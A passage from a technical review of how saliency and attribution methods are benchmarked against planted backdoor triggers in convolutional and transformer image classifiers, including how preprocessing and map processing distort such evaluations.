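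Across all seven methods and all single-trigger networks, the average IoU was nearly the same for the three trigger sizes (0.42, 0.44 and 0.41, from smallest to largest), but the average recovering rate fell from 0.79 to 0.69 to 0.62. A method that misses half of a 20 × 20 trigger leaves 200 pixels, while one that misses half of a 60 × 60 trigger leaves 1,800, and the larger remnant is presumably more likely to activate the backdoor. The methods therefore located large triggers about as well as small ones, but the same relative error lowered the recovering rate more. This description is more accurate than Lin and colleagues' statement that the methods are not effective at detecting large triggers.

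The trigger's position had a clearer effect. In the corner, six of the seven methods had average IoUs between 0.42 and 0.48, too close to rank. At random positions, the input gradient, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM all rose above 0.5, while LIME, feature ablation and occlusion fell below 0.4.

Occlusion and feature ablation benefit when the trigger lines up with their fixed windows and blocks, and they lose this advantage when the trigger is placed at random. With the trigger in the corner, occlusion's IoU was nearly the same on all three architectures, at 0.54, 0.54 and 0.53 for 60 × 60 triggers and 0.70 on each for textured triggers. Because the networks are so different, this similarity probably reflects the layout of the windows more than anything the networks learned. With 60 × 60 triggers at random positions, occlusion's IoU dropped to 0.10 on VGG-16, 0.11 on ResNet-50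 and 0.23 on AlexNet.

### How much weight the rankings can bear

Lin and colleagues trained one network for each setting, so a quirk of a single network can look like an effect of trigger size or position. Guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 with a corner trigger went from 0.50 to 0.74 to 0.29 as the trigger grew. There is no obvious reason why 40 pixels should be the ideal size, and a second network might well have given a different pattern.

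The number of photographs also limits the comparison. If a network has 70% clean accuracy, at most about 70 of the 100 photographs are usable, and a recovering rate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. LIME had the best recovering rate, or tied for it, on eight single-trigger networks, all with triggers of 20 × 20 or 40 × 40 pixels, but its lead was four points or less on six of them. Its lead is more convincing on networks with eight triggers, where it was sometimes much larger (1.00 against 0.69 for the runner-up on one AlexNet).

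For some networks the sample may have been much smaller. On the VGG-16 with differently shaped triggers at random positions, every method's recovering rate is 0.25, 0.75 or 1.00. On the corresponding ResNet-50, the rates are 0.14, 0.43, 0.86 and 1.00, all multiples of one seventh. These rates would result if only four photographs had counted for the VGG-16 and seven for the ResNet-50, although the reported accuracy and attack success rate should have left about 50. Two of LIME's four losses with eight triggers come from these networks, so those two losses may not mean much.

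The study also has no control maps. An IoU of 0.45 between two boxes is far above chance for a trigger covering 1% to 7% of the image, but without controls we don't know how well an edge detector would have scored on a plain grey square.

### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues applied 16 off-the-shelf methods from the Captum library to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same backdoors, and included an edge detector in the comparison. The triggers were 64 × 64 pixel pictures, such as a smiley or a strawberry, pasted at random positions. For each network, they computed maps on 100 photographs from outside the target class.

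The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In the first version, which measured the L1 distance between map and mask, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always scored worse than a blank map. In the published version, which used the correlation between map and mask, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: the input gradient, feature ablation, LIME, feature permutation (which shuffles pixels between images) and Shapley value sampling. The other ten did not.

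The change of score can explain this reversal even if the maps stayed exactly the same. A 64 × 64 patch covers a share $p$ = 0.082 of the image. For a map with values between 0 and 1 whose average is $m_T$ on the trigger and $m_B$ on the background, the two scores are

$$L_1 = p\,(1-m_T) + (1-p)\,m_B, \qquad r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_T-m_B}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the map's values. Suppose an edge detector responds to outlines all over the photograph and somewhat more on the patch, while a gradient map is almost empty apart from scattered specks:

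| Map | $m_T$ | $m_B$ | $s$ | L1 distance (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gradient map | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blank map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | undefined |

L1 distance ranks the blank map best, then the gradient map, then the edge detector, simply because each marks more than the one before. Correlation ignores a map's overall brightness and measures only whether its high values coincide with the trigger, and the edge detector scores best on it. The published ranking, which uses correlation, is therefore more meaningful than the L1 ranking.

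Five of the six methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten gradient-based methods did, the input gradient, which is also the simplest. Captum's default settings may be part of the reason, because they return absolute values for the input gradient but signed values for methods such as integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. If positive and negative pixels alternate within the trigger, they cancel in the correlation, and a map that marks the trigger strongly can still score close to zero.

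Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion can struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. They doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. But networks learn backdoors unusually well, so a trigger may be much easier to find than an ordinary flaw, which makes the poor results more worrying. The attribution test was a preliminary to their main experiment, in which people tried to recognise triggers from synthesised images.

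They write that, as far as they know, no earlier debugging test of saliency methods had included occlusion. But Lin and colleagues had tested it on backdoored networks in 2020, and it performed much worse there.

### Faint and obvious triggers

Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on CIFAR-10, the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset and ImageNet, with triggers that ranged from almost invisible to opaque. Their benchmark, BackX, is based on four requirements for a sound test. The network must stay the same during the test, which rules out retraining. The test images must resemble those the network was trained on, which is a problem for ordinary deletion tests. The right answer must be verifiable, and the score must be sensitive to small differences between maps.

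A backdoor fully meets the first requirement and approximately meets the second. The requirement for a verifiable answer is harder to meet because of the trigger generalisation that Ya and colleagues found. To meet the last requirement, Yang and colleagues track logits as well as predicted classes. They also process all the maps the same way and keep the choice of explained output constant, since changing either can alter a ranking.

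A simple calculation supports their explanation of why more visible triggers were no easier to find, namely that a network can learn an obvious trigger without fine adjustments to its weights. If a translucent trigger has opacity $\alpha$ and the network is roughly linear near the image, the trigger raises the target logit by about

$$\sum_{i\in T} g_i\,\alpha\,(\Delta_i - x_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, $\Delta_i$ the trigger's value there and $x_i$ the photograph's. Suppose the trigger has nine pixels, each differing from the photograph by 0.5, and the network needs to raise the logit by 10. With an opaque trigger, the gradient at each pixel has to be 10/(9 × 0.5), or 2.2. With an opacity of 0.1 it has to be 22. A gradient map could therefore show a faint trigger more brightly than an obvious one. Integrated gradients, with the clean photograph as its reference, would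 give the trigger a total of 10 in both cases.

This seems to conflict with the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues, in which attribution depended mostly on whether a watermark was present and hardly on what the network had learned. But those experiments compared a visible watermark with no watermark. A conspicuous pattern can receive attribution whether or not the network has learned to use it, while a network that depends on a faint pattern has to be very sensitive to it. Both effects could occur in the same map.

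Nikulins backdoored medical image classifiers by changing every pure black pixel from zero to one. No person would notice this change, but in many scans it covers the entire black background. Nikulins also used Perlin noise and a physical mark as triggers. Of these, only the mark has a compact mask to score saliency maps against.

### Computing cost

Backpropagation methods such as the input gradient and Grad-CAM need about one forward and one backward pass through the network. Guided Grad-CAM takes roughly as long as its two components combined. Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME, which run the network many times per image, were far slower on every architecture in Lin and colleagues' tests. Feature ablation was the slowest, taking more than 75 seconds per map for VGG-16 on an Nvidia T4 graphics card. At that rate, making 100 maps for each of the 12 VGG-16 networks would take more than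 25 hours.

Computing time matters less for explaining one puzzling error than for a benchmark with several networks per setting. It also depends on choices that affect the quality of the map. For example, halving the step between occlusion windows in both directions makes the map finer but roughly quadruples the number of runs.

### Where the studies agree and clash

| Question | Findings | Likely reason for any clash |
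|---|---|---|
| Do the methods reliably mark the trigger? | Mostly not, according to both Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues | No clash |
| Are more conspicuous triggers easier to find? | Larger ones had no higher IoU on average (Lin); more visible ones were no easier (Yang) | No clash |
| Is occlusion good? | Best of 16 (Casper); poor for large triggers at random positions (Lin) | Window settings, trigger colour, single box |
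| Is Guided Grad-CAM good? | Best or near the best on IoU (Lin); no better than an edge detector on average (Casper) | Box against pixel-by-pixel score, signed values |
| Is LIME good? | Best recovering rate but mediocre IoU (Lin); modestly better than an edge detector (Casper) | Recovering rate does not penalise large boxes |

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (Subramanya, 2024) agrees with the earlier studies on the first question. It reports that interpretation algorithms highlight triggers effectively on transformers but not on convolutional networks.

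The results conflict most sharply on occlusion, because both studies tested it under such similar conditions, using ResNet-50, random positions and triggers of about the same size (60 × 60 and 64 × 64 pixels). One possible reason is the trigger's colour. Occlusion's patch is grey when the fill value is zero and the images are normalised, so covering the middle of a grey square changes almost nothing, whereas covering part of a smiley destroys it. Occlusion did better on Lin and colleagues' coloured, shaped and textured triggers, with an average IoU of 0.38 at random positions against 0.29 for the grey squares, though those triggers may also have differed in size. Neither study varied the window size, which could matter as much. A small window leaves most of a large trigger visible, so the network's prediction may not change wherever the window is placed.

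Part of the difference comes from the scores used. If an occlusion map is brightest on the trigger but also has a weak response in the opposite corner, its correlation with the mask falls only slightly. However, a box around both regions covers most of the image, so the IoU falls sharply.

The box has the opposite effect for Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps consist of thin lines. A box around the lines fills in the gaps and can fit a square trigger closely, whereas every gap lowers a pixel-by-pixel correlation. An engineer who only wants to know where to look would prefer the box-based measure.

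LIME's results vary the most. Its IoU averaged about 0.4 in Lin and colleagues' single-trigger tests, but between 0.88 and 1.00 for the triggers that Ya and colleagues designed for small CIFAR-10 images. LIME can mark a trigger exactly only if the segmentation makes it a separate superpixel, which may be much more likely for a white square of a few pixels on a 32 × 32 image than for a grey square on a large, cluttered photograph. Scoring all the methods on the same networks with several segmentations and window sizes would show how much of each ranking is due to the method and how much to its settings.

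## Whether rankings carry over to vision transformers

Most comparisons so far used convolutional networks, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that a ranking of attribution methods carries over to some transformers but not to others, mainly because Grad-CAM and its relatives behave differently on the latter. Neither benchmark used planted features, and the few planted-feature tests on transformers don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the attribution method.

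### What changes in a transformer

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In each layer, attention mixes the tokens of these patches, and the class token, from which the network predicts the label, takes in

$$\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right) v_i$$

where $q$ is the class token's query vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value vectors of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of the query. The better a token's key matches the query, the more that token contributes. The patch tokens mix in the same way, so after a few layers each of them also carries information about other parts of the image. A map built from late tokens may therefore highlight the place where the network stores the evidence instead of the place where the evidence appears.

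A vision transformer has no final convolutional map, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute. The usual solution is to drop the class token, arrange the patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a feature map. ViT-B/16 predicts the label from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the output and their gradient is zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use the tokens that enter that layer instead.

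Attention rollout can be used only if the network has a class token that attends to the whole image, and many newer transformers don't have one. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME run on any of these networks without changes.

### The limit set by patch size

Rollout and the adapted Grad-CAM give one value per patch, which limits how well they can outline a small trigger. A 20 × 20 trigger never lines up exactly with a grid of 16 × 16 patches. The table shows three trigger positions, assuming that a map marks each patch either completely or not at all.

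| Position of the trigger | Patches it touches | IoU if the map marks all of them | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right corner of the image | 4 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Centred where four patches meet | 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Centred on one patch | 9 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

In the corner, the trigger covers one whole patch and a strip 4 pixels wide in the neighbouring ones. Marking only the whole patch gives an IoU of 256/400 = 0.64. When the trigger is centred where four patches meet, each contains a quarter of it, and marking all 1,024 pixels gives the highest IoU. A trigger centred on one patch extends 2 pixels into each of the eight surrounding patches. A map that marked all nine would correctly include every patch containing part of the trigger, but its IoU would be only 0.17.

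Smoothly enlarging the map to the size of the image, as *DAVE* does for patch-based methods, hides the block edges but adds no detail. The limit on detail also differs between networks. The last maps of ResNet-50 and several newer transformers have cells of 32 × 32 pixels, so a higher IoU on ViT-B/16 may only reflect its finer grid.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a controlled comparison of 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers. Every network received the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs at the same resolution, and every map went through the same processing. The study compared the maps with human-annotated object outlines from the ImageNet-S dataset. Eleven methods ran on every network, while Rollout and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention, ran only on ViT-B/16.

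In the pointing game with a box around each object, the rank correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35 over all pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation varied between pairs in a clear pattern. The table gives each network's correlation with ResNet-50, calculated from the published scores. It also gives the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline for two methods. VarGrad is like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

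| Network | How it mixes the image | Rank correlation with ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a shrunken copy of the image | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Swin-B | attention within windows | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
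| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

ResNet-50's ranking predicts the rankings for four of the transformers fairly well but is useless for the two EfficientViTs, which replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear formula. Much of the mismatch comes from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which weights the gradients before averaging them. Excluding these two methods raises the correlation from 0.17 to 0.87 for EfficientViT-B2, from −0.15 to 0.33 for EfficientViT-B1, and from 0.48 to 0.65 for ViT-B/16.

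The pointing game may also understate how well rankings transfer. A random point lands in the box about 60% of the time, and eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so small differences decide their order. Nishankar and colleagues also scored six methods against the exact outlines. For those six, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 0.56 with boxes and 0.82 with outlines. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is near zero with both.

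Grad-CAM fails on the EfficientViTs even though both networks end in the spatial map it needs, a 7 × 7 grid like Swin-B's. Nishankar and colleagues found that activity varies much less across this grid than across Swin-B's, and suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole image. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM puts only 27% of its attribution on the object, compared with 18% for a random map.

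The reference is a human outline, so such a score could also be low because the network really relies on the background. VarGrad puts 57% on the object in the same network, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since nobody knows which of the two maps is right. The study also used one trained network per design, with sizes from about 9 million to 88 million weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

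Their attempt to measure faithfulness directly was uninformative. Faithfulness correlation measures whether altering random groups of pixels changes the output more when the groups have more attribution. The average scores for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and 0.09, and scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. With 20 random groups per image, correlations between unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, so these scores look like noise. Each group contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and altering so few scattered pixels probably barely changed the output.

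Some results carry over. Murphy and Shrestha tested their method, Reveal-IG, on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and it came first or second on every score for both models. The scores included the share of attribution inside human-drawn outlines and results from tests that alter pixels.

### How stable the maps are

Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much a map changes when the image barely does. Max-sensitivity adds a little noise $e$ to the image several times (three times in this study) and records the largest change in the map $M$:

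$$\max_{e}\;\lVert M(x+e) - M(x)\rVert$$

Zero means that the map stayed the same. Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, about 90 times as much.

A few images account for much of that gap. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the mean for ViT-B/16 was 18.1 but the median was 2.0, and one image reached 523. The median for ResNet-50 was 0.19, so on a typical image Grad-CAM++ was about ten times less stable on the transformer. For another 12 images it produced no usable map.

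The likely cause is a division in the method's formula. Grad-CAM++ gives each position a weight of the form

$$\frac{D_2}{2D_2 + \sum A\,D_3}$$

where $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score at that position, and the sum runs over the feature map $A$. If $D_2$ is 1 and the sum is −1.9, the weight is 10. If noise shifts the sum to −1.99, the weight jumps to 100. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention between all patches adds many terms of mixed sign to the sum, which often brings the denominator close to zero. Grad-CAM++ was indeed as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin-B, where attention stays within windows. But it was equally stable on PVT-v2, whose tokens attend to a shrunken copy of the whole image. ViT-B/16 also differs from both in using a class token, so the comparison doesn't settle which feature is responsible.

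Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16 (0.09), but it hit the object's box only 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point would.

### From photographs to medical scans

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR workshop, 2026) compares 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. The images come from ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT slices, retinal scans and tissue samples. The study uses insertion and deletion tests and two related scores, along with infidelity, which checks whether the attributions predict the effect of added noise, and sensitivity, which measures stability. Because it does not compare the maps with planted features or human annotations, it can show that rankings differ,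 but not which map is correct.

Averaged over all datasets and scores, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad dropped to tenth on ViT-Base, ahead only of a control that integrates gradients in random directions. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that averaging over noise harms the gradients of attention layers. Their ImageNet results don't support this, because SmoothGrad's average rank there was 4.50 on both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. The drop comes from the medical datasets, for which they used MedViT instead of the ViT they used on ImageNet.

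How much the rankings changed depended on the score. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a combination of SmoothGrad with integrated gradients had the three highest insertion scores on every network, although SmoothGrad tied for third on ViT-Base. Infidelity hardly separated the methods anywhere. Sensitivity changed far more:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
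| IG-IDGI | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

*Sensitivity on ImageNet (lower is more stable). IG-IDGI is a variant of integrated gradients that filters out noise at each step.*

Guided backpropagation had the same insertion and deletion scores as the plain gradient on both transformers, to three decimal places. The method differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles ReLU, and these networks normally use a smooth function instead. Its rank on a standard transformer is therefore the same as the plain gradient's.

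The overall ranks deserve some caution. Two of the six scores should measure different things but have identical values in every row of the supplement, so one score effectively counts twice. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 for ImageNet is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement. Kowsar and colleagues also attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training because, they say, both use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The supplement lists a ViT with 16 × 16 patches, so patch size could explain some of those differences.

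### Planted triggers in transformers

Few studies have scored saliency maps against planted features in transformers. Exceptions include FunnyBirds, which uses cartoon birds, and *BEAM*, which uses a hand-designed transformer that was not trained on images. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test. It planted the same kind of trigger, a 30 × 30 patch, in three convolutional networks and three networks with attention.

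They used a hidden-trigger attack, which slightly alters training images of the target class so that the network represents them like images of another class stamped with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training images. To test the maps, they covered the area around each map's highest value with a black square the size of the trigger, then measured how much the square overlapped the trigger and how often the attack still worked. The results are averages over ten pairs of classes.

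| Network | Attack success rate | After covering | IoU of square and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55% | 49% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 42% | 43% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 37% | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | 61% | 16% | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 38% | 14% | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 84% | 31% | 0.66 |

The difference is large. An IoU of 0.47 means the square is off by about 6 pixels in each direction, whereas ResNet-50's 0.04 is not far above the 0.01 expected from a randomly placed square. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the architecture, not the attribution method, causes the difference.

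Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because they used Grad-CAM and similar methods on the convolutional networks but GradRollout on the transformers. GradRollout multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the class score, which makes rollout specific to a class. All three methods they tried on ResNet-18 failed, so the failure there isn't peculiar to Grad-CAM. But all three belong to the same broad family, and they didn't test any method on both kinds of network.

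The attack also worked less often on most of the convolutional networks. When the trigger has no effect and ResNet-50 classifies a stamped image correctly, a faithful map need not mark the trigger. Lower success rates can't explain the whole gap in IoU, since PatchConv had nearly the same success rate as ResNet-50 and a much higher IoU. PatchConv is mostly convolutional but combines its final features with an attention layer. That layer, or the GradRollout maps it makes possible, may matter more than the rest of the network.

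Convolutional networks can also do much better than this with Grad-CAM, as Lin and colleagues' ResNet-50 did with a large corner trigger. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that saliency maps have worked on convolutional networks when the trigger was visible in training. They trained only the last layer of each network, so the other layers never learned to detect the trigger. Training the whole network might give different maps.

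The dataset in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) comes close to what a better test would need. Its images are CIFAR-10 photographs with items of clothing placed on them and an added cue that agrees with the label up to 95% of the time. The study trains a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on the same images. However, it tests ways of training networks to avoid the cue, so its reference mask covers the clothing. Scoring the maps against the cue instead, after checking that both networks use it, would make this a planted-feature comparison.

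### A fair comparison across architectures

A fair test would plant the same trigger in the same photographs and use the same score for every network. It could include ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, Swin-B and an EfficientViT. The two ViTs differ mainly in patch size, so comparing them would isolate its effect. All layers should be trainable, and the trigger should be textured, blend in with its surroundings and appear at random positions, so that it doesn't favour any network's grid.

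Architectures differ in how readily they learn a backdoor. In the 2024 study by Subramanya and colleagues, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded on 23% of images for ResMLP, a network without attention, and on 82% for CaiT. The experimenter should therefore poison enough images that the attack succeeds more than, say, 95% of the time on every network, and score only the stamped images that all of them assign to the target class.

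The main ranking should include only methods that run on every network. The experimenter should report rollout and related methods separately and choose Grad-CAM's layer for each architecture in advance. Yang and colleagues' scores would work for any architecture, although none of the nine methods they tested is based on attention. To allow for different grids, the experimenter could score each map twice, once pixel by pixel and once after averaging both map and mask over 32 × 32-pixel blocks. If ViT-B/16 does better than ViT-B/32 only on the pixel-by-pixel score, its finer grid is the likely reason.

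Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth offer a useful second check in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They train each network on images with missing patches, so that it is used to deleted patches before the test, and then compare each patch's attribution with the drop in output when that patch is deleted. They designed this score to compare networks as well as attribution methods, and it doesn't require a planted feature.

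The experiment needs several training runs per architecture, because a correlation of 0.48 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is hard to interpret alone. If the rankings from two ResNet-50s trained from different starting weights correlated at 0.9, the architecture would clearly matter. If they correlated at only 0.5, switching to a transformer would change the ranking about as much as retraining the same network. Five runs of each of five architectures would give 10 pairs of networks within each architecture and 25 between any two architectures. Training a clean partner for every backdoored network would make 50 networks in total.

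## How preprocessing and map processing change the result

Software usually resizes, crops and normalises a photograph before a classifier receives it. It may also merge the saliency map's colour channels, discard its negative values or blur the map before an evaluator scores it. These steps sometimes affect the score more than the choice of attribution method does.

Preprocessing can affect a planted-feature test in three ways, and each needs its own check:

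- It can change what the network learns. To find out, train new networks on images prepared each way and compare what they rely on.
- It can damage or remove the planted feature. To find out, measure the attack success rate again after every preprocessing step.
- It can change only the map. To find out, keep the network's outputs identical while changing the preprocessing, and compare the maps.

### Identical predictions, different maps

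Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, isolated the effect on the map. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. Every image $x$ becomes $x+m$, where $m$ is −1 at every pixel, and only the biases in the first layer change:

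$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

The shift cancels because $w^\top(x+m) + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x + b_1$. The two networks therefore have the same weights, gradients and accuracy (98.3%), and they give the same output for every digit.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency method should be as sensitive to such a change as the network is, a requirement they call input invariance. Here the change does not affect the network, so the maps should be identical before and after it. The input gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test. The gradient multiplied by the input, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference failed. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

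A two-pixel linear classifier shows the cause. Suppose its score is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ is part of a white digit and $x_2$ is black background.

| | Coded 0 to 1 | Coded −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Bias | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

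When a saliency method multiplies by the input, shifting the input values changes the map. The map highlights only the digit under one coding and only the background under the other.

The arithmetic of integrated gradients is correct in both codings, although Kindermans and colleagues count the change in attributions as a failure. An all-zero image is black in the first coding and white in the second. The white image has a score of 5, so the attributions add up to 2 − 5 = −3. The reference has changed from black to white without the user noticing, so a study should describe its reference as an image ("black") and not only as a number ("zero").

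### What normalisation and the reference image can repair

The black reference passed because Kindermans and colleagues set it to the lowest pixel value in the shifted data, so it shifted with the images. It failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform value to every image. The biases can absorb this shift too, but a uniformly black reference no longer matches the shifted data, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

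They even made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. For a pixel with value $x$ and gradient $g$, the shift that produces a desired attribution $\hat s$ is

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{g} - x$$

If the pixel is 0.1, the gradient is 2 and the desired attribution is 0.5, a shift of 0.15 makes the gradient times the input 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Integrated gradients showed the cat with both the black and the zero reference. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary together with a neuron's output, did not show the cat.

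Normalisation corrects some input shifts but not others. Subtracting one average per colour channel, as is usual for ImageNet, removes a uniform shift but leaves the checkerboard. Subtracting a separate average for each pixel position would remove both, because the checkerboard is the same in every image. Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations could still cause problems.

A more direct remedy for integrated gradients is to choose an ordinary image as the reference and preprocess it the same way as the photographs. Then $(x+m) - (x'+m) = x - x'$, so the constant shift $m$ cancels, whatever its pattern.

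Normalisation also changes which colour zero represents. With the usual ImageNet constants, a red value of 0 becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12 and a value of 1 becomes 2.25, so zero is close to mid-grey. Integrated gradients with a zero reference would therefore miss a mid-grey trigger, just as it misses a black trigger with a black reference. In brain scans, zero usually marks the space outside the brain, so Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, consider it a poor reference. For DeepLIFT they used the average of 10,000 training scans, though they describe that choice as ad hoc too.

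Better references seem to help on backdoored networks. Yang and colleagues recalculated the maps of four methods related to integrated gradients, using references that a separate procedure had selected as valid. Scores rose on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and ImageNet, but they rose less for darker images.

If the evaluator uses the clean photograph as the reference for its stamped copy, $x - x'$ is zero everywhere outside the trigger, so integrated gradients can put attribution only on the trigger. Even an untrained network would then get a perfect relevance mass, so the test needs a reference that someone could choose without having the clean photograph.

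### Cropping the image but not the mask

Researchers often resize ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and keep the central 224 × 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. If an experimenter stamps a 40 × 40 trigger in the bottom-right corner before the crop, only 24 × 24 pixels of it remain, or 36% of its area. If the evaluator still uses the full 40 × 40 mask as ground truth, even a perfect map has a recall of only 0.36.

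Shrinking the mask to 224 × 224 instead of cropping it causes an error that is harder to notice, because the mask then has the right size. The trigger's region in the mask becomes 35 × 35 pixels. It includes the 576 visible pixels of the trigger and 649 pixels outside it, so a perfect map has an IoU of 576/1,225, or 0.47.

Smaller triggers lose a larger share of their pixels. A 20 × 20 trigger in the corner keeps only 4 × 4 pixels, and a 3 × 3 trigger disappears. The evaluator would then score maps of ordinary photographs against a mask of the missing trigger.

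Stamping the feature after the crop avoids these problems. When the feature is already in the original photograph, the image and the mask have to go through the same steps. In their ImageNet comparison, Siegel and colleagues resized both the images and the object outlines to 256 × 256, then cropped them to 224 × 224.

Even with a corrected mask, the fragment of the trigger left after cropping may no longer work. A network trained only on whole triggers may not respond to a fragment, while one trained on images that were stamped and then randomly cropped may have learned to. The attack success rate on the cropped images shows whether the network still responds.

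### Resizing, blurring and compressing small triggers

Blurring hurts small triggers most. Suppose the software replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 pixels around it. A white 3 × 3 square on black keeps its full brightness only at the centre, its corners drop to 4/9, and the rest of the brightness spills into the surrounding ring of pixels. For a square with sides of $n$ pixels, the share of the brightness that stays inside is

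$$\left(\frac{n-\tfrac{2}{3}}{n}\right)^2$$

That is 60% for a 3 × 3 trigger and 97% for a 40 × 40 one.

Blurring weakens fine texture more than plain colour. In a 3 × 3 checkerboard with five pixels at +1 and four at −1, averaging the nine pixels reduces the centre to 1/9, which removes most of the contrast. This is a problem because texture keeps a network from relying only on a trigger's outline. Stripes several pixels wide are a reasonable compromise.

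Shrinking an image usually involves averaging. Halving the width and height averages each 2 × 2 block into one pixel, so a white 3 × 3 square that starts at the edge of a block on a black background becomes four pixels with values of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Some resizing software keeps every second pixel instead of averaging, so a line one pixel wide may disappear, depending on its position.

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, generally more coarsely for the finest ones. A faint or finely textured trigger can therefore vanish. The rounding also changes pixels elsewhere in the block, so a 3 × 3 trigger that lies where four blocks meet can alter all 256 pixels in those blocks. The clean and stamped images then also differ outside the mask, which weakens the argument that any change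 in the prediction must come from inside it.

The evaluator can find out where the images really differ by running both through the full preprocessing $g$:

$$M_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |g(x')_i - g(x)_i| > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

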